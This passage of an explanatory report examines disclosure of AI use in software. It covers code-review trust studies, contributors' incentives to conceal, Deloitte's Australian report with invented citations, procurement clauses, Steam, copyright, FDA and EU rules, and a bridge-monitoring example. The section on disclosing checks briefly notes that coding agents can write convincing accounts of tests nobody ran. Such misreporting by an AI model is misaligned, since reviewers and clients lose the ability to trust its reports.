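In their experiments, Singh and colleagues kept the code the same and changed only the label. The survey by Rahman and colleagues asked about two kinds of pull request that often differ in more than their authorship. Of the 158 respondents who found AI-authored pull requests harder to approve, 40.5% complained that these pull requests missed the project's context, and 26.6% mentioned their size or volume. A reviewer can distrust a typical AI-authored pull request for these reasons and still judge a small, clear revision the same way whatever its label.

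Lower trust may also be justified. If AI-authored pull requests in a reviewer's project contain more errors, asking for more evidence is sensible. The survey cannot show whether reviewers' trust matches the quality of the code they receive.

Respondents' reports may also differ from their behaviour. The questions put human and AI authorship side by side, which could have encouraged respondents to think about how their standards ought to differ. Many answered that they treat both the same, but nobody observed their reviews. Rahman and colleagues recruited through public email addresses and LinkedIn, so people with strong views on AI-generated code may have been more likely to take part.

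Reviewers who want more evidence may lack the time to get it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its developers to double their output. As their AI use accumulated, developers produced about 1.5 times as many pull requests, which was more than reviewers could handle, and much of the work then moved from people to automated review. Reviewers under that pressure may approve changes that don't meet the standard they would describe in a survey.

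Singh's participants made a single decision about code they would never have to maintain. The survey found some of its largest differences on matters this task left out, such as whether anyone will answer questions about the code or repair it later. An AI label may have more effect in a project where these things matter, but no experiment has shown that it does.

### What disclosure costs the contributor

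If reviewers trust AI-authored code less, contributors who disclose AI use may face more questions and a longer wait than those who conceal it. One maintainer wrote on the kernel mailing list that they use such disclosures to decide "what level of priority to give" a patch. Torvalds believed many contributors were ashamed to admit using AI tools.

The measured reaction to disclosure is milder than feared. Kraishan studied 14,300 commits in 7,393 repositories and found that those explicitly crediting an AI tool drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments, but the comments stayed neutral in tone. The choice of tool predicted people's responses much better than whether the commit explicitly credited it.

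However, Kraishan found the commits by searching their messages for words such as "copilot" and "claude", so the study mostly compares explicit credit with vaguer mentions of AI. It leaves out contributors who concealed their AI use completely. Commits with explicit credit may also have contained more AI-generated code, which would attract more questions regardless of disclosure. Extra questions from reviewers are not necessarily a penalty, since one purpose of disclosure is to prompt them.

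Suspicion can also hurt people who have nothing to disclose. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories in which, as AI-generated contributions increased, the merge rate for one-time contributors was an estimated 18.18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Worse submissions may explain much of the drop, but reviewers who no longer trust strangers' code could also reject good work that newcomers wrote without AI.

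A simple calculation shows why the incentive is hard to change. Let *D* be what disclosure costs the contributor, *P* the penalty for concealment and *q* the chance that maintainers discover it. A contributor who considers only their own interests will conceal AI use if:

*q* × *P* < *D*

Suppose disclosing AI use means an extra hour of answering questions, and maintainers discover one in ten concealed uses. Disclosure is then the better choice for the contributor only if the penalty for being caught is worse than losing ten hours. Many people disclose because they think it is right, but the calculation still matters for a project that gets most of its contributions from strangers.

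### Three ways to make honesty cheaper

Projects can penalise concealment more heavily or try harder to detect it. lechynte.srht.site's *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* collects arguments about this from a discussion of the rules for GCC, a widely used compiler. One participant argued, as Babka did about the kernel's rule, that unenforceable rules encourage dishonesty. Another replied that people who hide their AI use have to keep answering questions about code they did not write, and eventually slip up. A maintainer of Linux manual pages reported that newcomers' AI use is easy to spot in non-trivial contributions.

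That maintainer can't know how many cases went unnoticed, though. Automated detection is also unreliable, so a heavier penalty would do more harm to people who are wrongly accused.

In a second approach, contributors disclose what they checked as well as what the AI did. This gives reviewers some of the evidence they want and could save them time, which would offset the downside of admitting AI use. For the login fix, the developer could write: "Claude Code wrote this line. I added a test for a token that expires at exactly the current time. It fails on the old code and passes on the new code."

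An agent can write a convincing account of checks that nobody ran. Among the respondents who found AI-authored pull requests harder to approve, 15.8% complained of weak or misleading evidence, including tests and explanations. Rahman and colleagues therefore recommend keeping model-generated claims separate from evidence that a person has validated. The developer's account of the login fix is useful mainly because the reviewer can run the new test on both versions.

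The third approach is to hold all code to the same standard. In the kernel discussion, one developer argued that the tool doesn't matter as long as the patch passes review. If reviewers ask everyone for a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence of testing and someone to maintain the code, disclosing AI use adds little work. Respondents in Rahman's survey did not automatically reject AI-written code, and meeting these requirements was among the reasons they were willing to review it.

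Under equal standards, reviewers could no longer use an author's track record as a shortcut. In the survey, 77.9% considered it when deciding how far to trust human-authored code. A team that demanded full evidence from a colleague with ten years of reliable work would have to do checks it now skips. If it kept the shortcut for trusted colleagues, newcomers would still face stricter review than established contributors, whether or not they used AI.

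Projects can ask every contributor about AI use. *AI Generated Code Isn’t Cheating* describes a pull request template that Mozilla.ai uses for this, so that answering becomes routine instead of feeling like a confession. A contributor who wants to hide AI use then has to leave the question blank or answer falsely. The low disclosure rates in the scientific Python projects suggest that a template alone may not increase disclosure much.

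At the kernel summit, Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a `Not-assisted-by` trailer for work done without AI. Arnd Bergmann said it would be useful for deciding whom to spend time helping. If maintainers used it that way, contributors would benefit from adding the trailer even if they had used AI, and maintainers could not reliably check.

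## Telling clients, customers and regulators about AI use

Clients, customers and regulators often see only the finished product, so they depend on what the supplier tells them.

Clients, customers and regulators may want to know whether developers used AI to make a product, for instance by having an agent write the code. They may also want to know about AI inside the product, such as a chatbot that answers users' questions. A product can have either one without the other, and many rules cover only one.

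### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the IT system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which automates penalties for people on welfare. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited works that do not exist.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* contains the letters that followed. On 22 August, the department sent Deloitte a journalist's questions about errors that a welfare academic had found in the firm's report, and asked for an answer the same day. References on five pages cited an invented book, and its supposed author confirmed that she had never written it. Another reference gave the wrong title for a real article. Deloitte cited it to support a point about modular system design, but according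 to the academic, the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. The report's summary of a Federal Court case also contained errors.

Deloitte apologised immediately and told the department that the problem was limited to poorly transcribed citations and references. In a letter to a different department, Finance, on 2 September, Deloitte disclosed that it had used generative AI to summarise the court case and to complete and format citations. It confirmed that these tools had probably contributed to the errors.

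The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI for another part of the review, the analysis of the system's code, but did not know that Deloitte was also using it for the work that went wrong. Deloitte wrote to Finance that the employment department had been told the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied that "at no point was the department advised" that AI was responsible, and asked Deloitte to correct the record in writing.

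Rishniw also asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. The payment had depended on the report meeting professional standards, and Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. According to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, the Finance Department later told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had refunded this sum, about 22% of the A$440,000 contract. The Greens wanted the government to stop outsourcing such work, but the figures are the department's.

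Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw a review of the report, and the firm sent a corrected version on 26 September, maintaining that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. The new version recorded the agreed use of AI on the technical work, but Deloitte's covering letter did not mention adding any statement about AI in the citations or the case summary. Region, a Canberra news site, reports that the version published on 3 October removed more than a dozen errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced that version on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

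Deloitte's Australian chief executive accepted in *Apology* (2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Checking each reference would have revealed the invented ones, whether a model or a person had written them. Earlier disclosure could have prompted the department to check the references before publishing, though it would not have corrected anything by itself.

In a similar case in Canada, a C$1.6 million report on health staffing that Deloitte Canada wrote for Newfoundland and Labrador contained fake citations, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. Deloitte later admitted that its use of AI had caused them. The province changed its contract templates ten days after the news site first reported the problem. paNOW's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors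 thought to be AI* (2026) reports that bidders must now declare whether they intend to use AI to complete the contract.

### What a contract clause covers

Australia published optional model contract clauses on AI on 17 March 2025, about three months after the department hired Deloitte. AGS's *Legal update no. 327* (2025), from the government's lawyers, explains that agencies can use the clauses when a supplier may use AI to provide a service, or when they are buying an AI system.

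Mallesons' *The DTA's Model AI Clauses*, a law firm's guide for agencies, interprets the consent clause as requiring approval even if a software supplier uses AI only to help with coding. The firm also warns that if a contract does not restrict AI, suppliers may already be using it without the agency's knowledge.

The government then went further for two panels of approved suppliers, one for management advice and one for staffing. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* reports a plan to make all these suppliers declare any intended use of AI when they quote for work. An email from the Department of Finance describes the resulting forms. The agency first chooses whether to allow AI. If it allows AI, the supplier describes its proposed use, and the parts the agency approves go into the order.

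The Department of Finance's *Schedule 6* (2025), the order template for management advice, contains the wording. If the agency refuses consent, the supplier "must not use any AI Systems in the delivery of the Ordered Services". If the agency agrees, these terms apply:

| Subject | Words in the template | What it would mean for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | "to the extent of and in accordance with the following specifications" | The supplier may use the agent only for the approved tasks |
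| Named tools | "The names of the AI Systems that will be used" | The supplier names Claude Code or Codex |
| Client data | "what Commonwealth data or information would be input, processed or stored" | The answer has to include any client files the agent reads, since the harness sends their contents to the model's provider |
| Checking | "quality assurance checks on the AI System outputs" | The supplier has to test and review the code |
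| Records | "detailed records of the AI System used" | The records must also cover other systems the agent interacts with, such as MCP servers |
| Responsibility | "fully responsible for the performance of the Contract" | The supplier cannot blame the agent for a fault |

These terms address the gap in the Deloitte case by requiring the supplier to describe what each tool is for. An order that listed AI only for code analysis would not have allowed Deloitte to use it for citations. But this would have worked only if Deloitte had followed the order, and the agency might not have noticed a breach until somebody found the errors.

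Consent for each use can also become impractical, because an agent may write code, look up documentation and draft a manual in one session. Mallesons advises agencies to decide whether to approve a system for a range of uses or to approve each use individually, which could delay a large project. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel* (July 2026), a guide for buyers, warns that excluding AI altogether could make a project slower and more expensive.

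The duty to check outputs also has a limit. Mallesons says a supplier probably can't guarantee the accuracy of everything a model produces, but can check what it delivers to the client. This distinction is useful for software because an agent may produce several broken versions before one passes, and the client needs assurance only about the version it receives.

Keeping records may cost the supplier money, and it could pass that cost on to the client. Mallesons also notes that under the original model clauses, the supplier's duty to hand over records applies only while it is using AI for that client. An agency that wants to investigate a fault a year after that use ends would need to extend the duty.

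The ban on particular systems may be the hardest term to comply with. The template bans DeepSeek's products and lets agencies add others. The supplier must keep banned products out of "any part of the supply chain", or the agency may end the contract immediately. A typical program depends on open-source libraries, whose authors often don't disclose the tools they used. Mallesons takes the supply chain to include direct and indirect suppliers, but it is unclear whether this includes a volunteer who published a free library. If it does, few software firms could prove they comply.

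How much a "fully responsible" supplier would have to pay depends partly on the liability cap in the panel's main agreement, which the template keeps unless the agency changes it. That agreement also requires professional indemnity insurance of at least A$2 million per occurrence. Deloitte's refund came from an instalment tied to delivery of the final report, and the Finance guide recommends linking payments to milestones. A client that has already paid in full has less leverage when it discovers a problem.

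### British and American buyers

The UK Government's *Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* (2023, updated February 2025) gives buyers example questions instead of contract terms. The questions cover whether the supplier used AI to write its bid, whether somebody checked the result, and any AI "used as part of the products/services you intend to provide". Buyers must not score the answers, so a supplier does not lose marks for disclosing AI use. Buyers can still set their own scored questions.

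If a software firm used an agent to write a program that contains no AI, it could answer the third question either way. It could say "no" because AI is not part of the product, or "yes" because AI was arguably part of the service of developing it. The accompanying guidance supports the second reading, since it suggests that buyers ask about AI used to deliver services that are not themselves AI services. A buyer who wants to know about coding agents would do better to ask about them explicitly.

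In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, first proposed a broad rule for suppliers of AI. Its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for AI capabilities. The draft required contractors to disclose "all AI systems used in performance of this contract" within 30 days of the award and to use only American systems.

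The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, with some changes that industry groups had requested, according to Robles (2026), *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, explains that the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of that model. It does not apply if the contractor uses a language model only in its internal systems.

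A contractor that writes an ordinary payroll program with Codex on its own computers would therefore have nothing to disclose under this clause. The clause applies if the payroll program includes an assistant that answers employees' questions from government records. The contractor must then pass the requirements on to relevant subcontractors and report a material violation within 72 hours. GSA still has to complete formal rulemaking, so the wording could change again.

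### Engineers and their seals

When no contract requires disclosure, professional ethics may not require it either. The US National Society of Professional Engineers' Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on anonymised cases. Case 24-2 concerned an engineer who used AI to draft a report and to produce design documents for the same client, without mentioning it.

The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing its main facts with professional journals, but gave the design documents only a high-level review. The client found misaligned dimensions in them, and safety features required by local regulations were missing. The board objected to the inadequate review of the designs and to the engineer putting the client's private information into a public AI tool without permission, but not to the use of AI itself.

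The board compared AI with other software that engineers use in design, and concluded that the engineer had no duty to tell the client about using AI unless the contract required it. This is more permissive than most open-source rules that take a position on disclosure. It also leaves it to the client to ask, although the client may know less than the engineer about the available tools.

One argument for the board's view is that clients hire engineers for their judgement, and engineers are responsible for that judgement whichever program did the calculation. But clients can't assess the risk to their confidential data without knowing where the data went. The board addressed this through the duty of confidentiality, which requires engineers to ask permission before putting a client's data into an outside tool. The client is then likely to learn about the AI anyway.

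In the United States, state law requires a licensed engineer to seal certain engineering documents, such as plans for public works. The seal identifies the engineer responsible for the document and indicates that they prepared it or were in responsible charge of it, meaning they had real control over the engineering decisions. The society's code forbids engineers to sign documents that were not prepared under their direction and control.

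An agent cannot hold a licence, so it cannot seal work. A seal covers the engineer's professional judgement, whereas the Linux kernel's sign-off mainly certifies the right to submit code. Sealing an agent's calculation without understanding it is like sealing a stranger's drawings. A state licensing board can suspend or revoke the engineer's licence for this, and the engineer's firm may also be liable under its contract with the client.

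The ethics board's opinions are advisory and based on the facts of particular cases. A state board or a court could reach a different conclusion, and a public client can require disclosure regardless of the profession's default.

### Players on Steam

Customers who buy finished software rarely negotiate a contract, so a shop may ask the developer on their behalf. Valve, which runs the computer game shop Steam, introduced an AI disclosure form in January 2024. It distinguishes two kinds of material:

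- Pre-generated content is material that the developer made with AI before release, such as artwork or music.
- Live-generated content is material that an AI system creates while the game is running, such as a character's replies to the player.

For content that AI generates while the game is running, developers also have to describe the safeguards that stop the game from producing illegal material. Valve shows much of the developer's answer on the game's store page, where players can read it before buying.

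Valve's original AI disclosure form listed code among its examples of pre-generated content. Read literally, the form required developers to disclose even a few lines accepted from a coding assistant. Valve narrowed the form in January 2026, explaining that many development tools now include AI and that it was not asking about efficiency gains from them. The form now focuses on content that ships with the game and that players consume, including art, sound, story and translations.

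A developer no longer has to disclose that an agent repaired a game's login code, but any tutorial text the agent writes belongs on the disclosure form because it is content that players read. Disclosure depends on what the player experiences, so the developer doesn't have to work out how much of the program an agent wrote.

This probably matches what many players want to know, since objections to AI in games often concern artists' and actors' work. Valve's form is not designed to reveal hidden risks in the code, such as a badly reviewed function that could expose a player's password, and it gives players no information about them. The experiments on reviewers give little reason to think that an "AI-written code" label would help players detect such a flaw.

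### Registering copyright in software

US copyright protects only human authorship, so the US Copyright Office's registration guidance of March 2023 requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material if the amount is more than trivial. Registration is voluntary, but the owner of a US work generally needs it before suing for infringement.

For a program that an agent partly wrote, the applicant would complete the standard application as follows:

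1. Name the human author. The applicant must not list the model or its maker as an author or co-author.
2. Describe what people contributed, such as source code they wrote or their creative selection and arrangement of the parts.
3. Exclude the AI-generated code in the section that limits the claim, with a short description such as "some source code generated by artificial intelligence".

The Office does not ask for the name of the model or a list of prompts. In a January 2025 report, it concluded that people who only write prompts generally do not control the output enough to be its authors. They can still claim what they add or change if it is creative enough. Changing `<` to `<=` in the login fix is unlikely to qualify because the change is so small, even though it may be important to how the program works.

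A developer who has worked with an agent for months may struggle to separate the two kinds of code. Line-by-line records can help, but they show only who edited each line, while the Office would ask whether that person contributed original expression.

An applicant who did not disclose AI-generated material can correct the record with a supplementary registration. But a court can disregard the registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. An opponent in a lawsuit therefore has a strong reason to look for such an error.

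This also matters to clients. Under the Australian panel's standard terms, the supplier owns the rights in what it creates and the agency gets a lasting licence, although an order can transfer ownership to the agency. If nobody holds US copyright in a piece of code, the supplier has none to transfer. The client can still use the code but may be unable to stop others from copying it.

### Evidence for medicines and aircraft

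The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is mainly concerned with whether it can rely on the evidence it receives. In January 2025, it published non-binding draft guidance on AI that companies use to produce information supporting decisions about whether a drug is safe, effective or well made.

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants a model to predict which trial participants are at low risk. Those participants could go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for monitoring. The company would follow seven steps:

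1. State the question, here which participants can safely go home.
2. Define the model's role, including whether other evidence will also inform the decision.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much influence the model has and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible enough for this role.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
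7. Decide whether the model is adequate.

The risk in this example is high if the decision rests on the model alone, because a participant wrongly classified as low-risk could have the reaction at home. The company can reduce the model's influence by adding another test. The company records the results in a credibility assessment report, which it may include in its submission or keep available for the FDA. The FDA encourages companies to discuss the plan early, while they can still change it.

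The guidance does not cover AI that only makes work more efficient, such as by drafting the text of a submission, provided it does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. An agent that corrects the grammar in a report is clearly outside the guidance. An agent that writes the statistical program for a trial is harder to classify, because it does not predict anything about patients but a mistake in its code could change the trial's result. A company would be unwise to treat this use as outside the guidance without testing the program independently.

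The FDA published separate draft guidance in the same month on medical devices that contain AI. A heart monitor with a built-in model raises questions about how the model performs and changes over time, whereas using an agent to write a monitor's conventional software raises questions about how the manufacturer verified the code.

Aviation deals more directly with tools that write code. The US Federal Aviation Administration recognises DO-178C, an industry standard for aircraft software, in guidance that predates coding agents. Under the standard, a manufacturer that uses a tool to replace or automate a required step must either fully verify the tool's output by the usual methods or qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for that purpose.

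A language model would be very difficult to qualify for critical code because its output can vary and its developer may change it, so the practical choice is to verify everything the agent writes. The manufacturer's plans and verification records are more useful to the regulator than a label naming the model because they show what somebody checked.

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, sets several transparency duties for providers and deployers of AI systems. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

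- Providers must ensure that people who interact directly with an AI system know that it is one, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that machines can read and detect.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty for text does not apply if a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility.

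The second duty could affect coding agents, since source code is written as text, but the wording of Article 50 alone does not settle whether it does. The article does not mention code, nor does it limit text to prose. The Act's preamble justifies marking by the risks of misinformation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception, which are more relevant to a fake news story than to a sorting function.

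Systems are also exempt if they assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user provides. This exemption might cover an agent that renames a variable, but it would be hard to apply to one that writes a whole program.

Even if the duty covers code, it falls on the company that provides the agent. A software firm that uses Claude Code is not responsible under this provision for marking its output, but a firm that builds its own coding agent and offers it to others could be. The Act requires marking to be effective and robust as far as technically feasible, so a Co-Authored-By trailer, which a developer can delete, would be a weak way to comply.

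The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, changed the timetable for marking and added no duty for programmers. Providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Newer systems got no extension. As of December 2026, the duty applies to both.

### A bridge-monitoring program

Suppose an American engineering firm uses Claude Code to write a program for a public road agency. The program reads strain gauges, sensors that measure how much the steel in a bridge stretches, and raises an alarm when the load looks dangerous. The agency's contract includes terms adapted from the Australian template, which was written for management advice but would need few changes. The firm could describe its AI use like this:

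| Item in the order | The firm's entry |
|---|---|
| AI system | Claude Code |
| Purpose | Writing and testing the program, and drafting the user manual |
| Extent | The agent drafts most of the code. A licensed engineer sets the alarm limits |
| Data handling | The agent works with invented sensor readings and receives no agency data |
| Oversight | A second engineer reviews every change. The agent has no credential for the live monitoring system |

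The last two entries are only as reliable as the limits on the agent's access. If the agent runs on an engineer's laptop that also holds the agency's files, the firm cannot safely promise that the agent receives no agency data. A sandbox that blocks access to those files would support that promise, and a separate test account would support the statement about credentials.

The engineer also needs to check the calculation. Steel typically has a stiffness of about 200,000 megapascals (MPa), and a gauge reading of 600 microstrain means that it has stretched by 600 millionths of its length. The stress is:

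200,000 MPa × 0.0006 = 120 MPa

If the agent's code divided the reading by a thousand instead of a million, it would report 120,000 MPa and raise constant false alarms. If it divided by a billion, it would report 0.12 MPa and could miss a real overload. Comparing the program's output with a hand calculation would reveal either mistake, but naming Claude Code in the contract would not.

If the alarm limits appear in an engineering document that requires a seal, the engineer who seals it takes professional responsibility for them. The contract requires the firm to tell the agency about the agent. Under the ethics board's opinion, the firm would not have had to do so if the contract had not addressed disclosure.

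The firm's duties would change if it added a built-in assistant that answers operators' questions about the bridge, or if it sold the program elsewhere:

| Rule | An agent wrote the program, but it contains no AI | The program also includes the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The road agency's contract | Disclose the tool, its purpose and extent, data handling and oversight | Disclose the same, and agree terms for the assistant |
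| UK example question on products and services | Unclear, so the firm should mention the agent | Disclose the assistant |
| US GSA clause | Does not apply if the firm uses the agent only in its internal systems | Applies if the assistant is a material feature and handles government data |
| US copyright registration | Exclude agent-written code from the claim | The same, since the assistant does not change who wrote the code |
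| EU Article 50 | No marking duty for the firm as a user of the agent | As the provider, tell operators that they are using AI unless this is obvious, and mark generated text |

If the road agency were in the EU and published the assistant's monthly summaries of the bridge's condition, it would itself have to disclose that AI wrote them, unless a person reviewed them and someone held editorial responsibility. This duty would not apply to summaries that only the maintenance crew reads.

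The firm also has to keep its entry in the order up to date. If it replaces Claude Code with Codex halfway through, or lets the agent read real sensor data to investigate a false alarm, it goes beyond what the agency approved. It should ask the agency first, even if the new tool is better. If the alarm later fails to detect an overload, the firm remains responsible under the contract, and the licensing board can ask the engineer who sealed the limits how they were checked.
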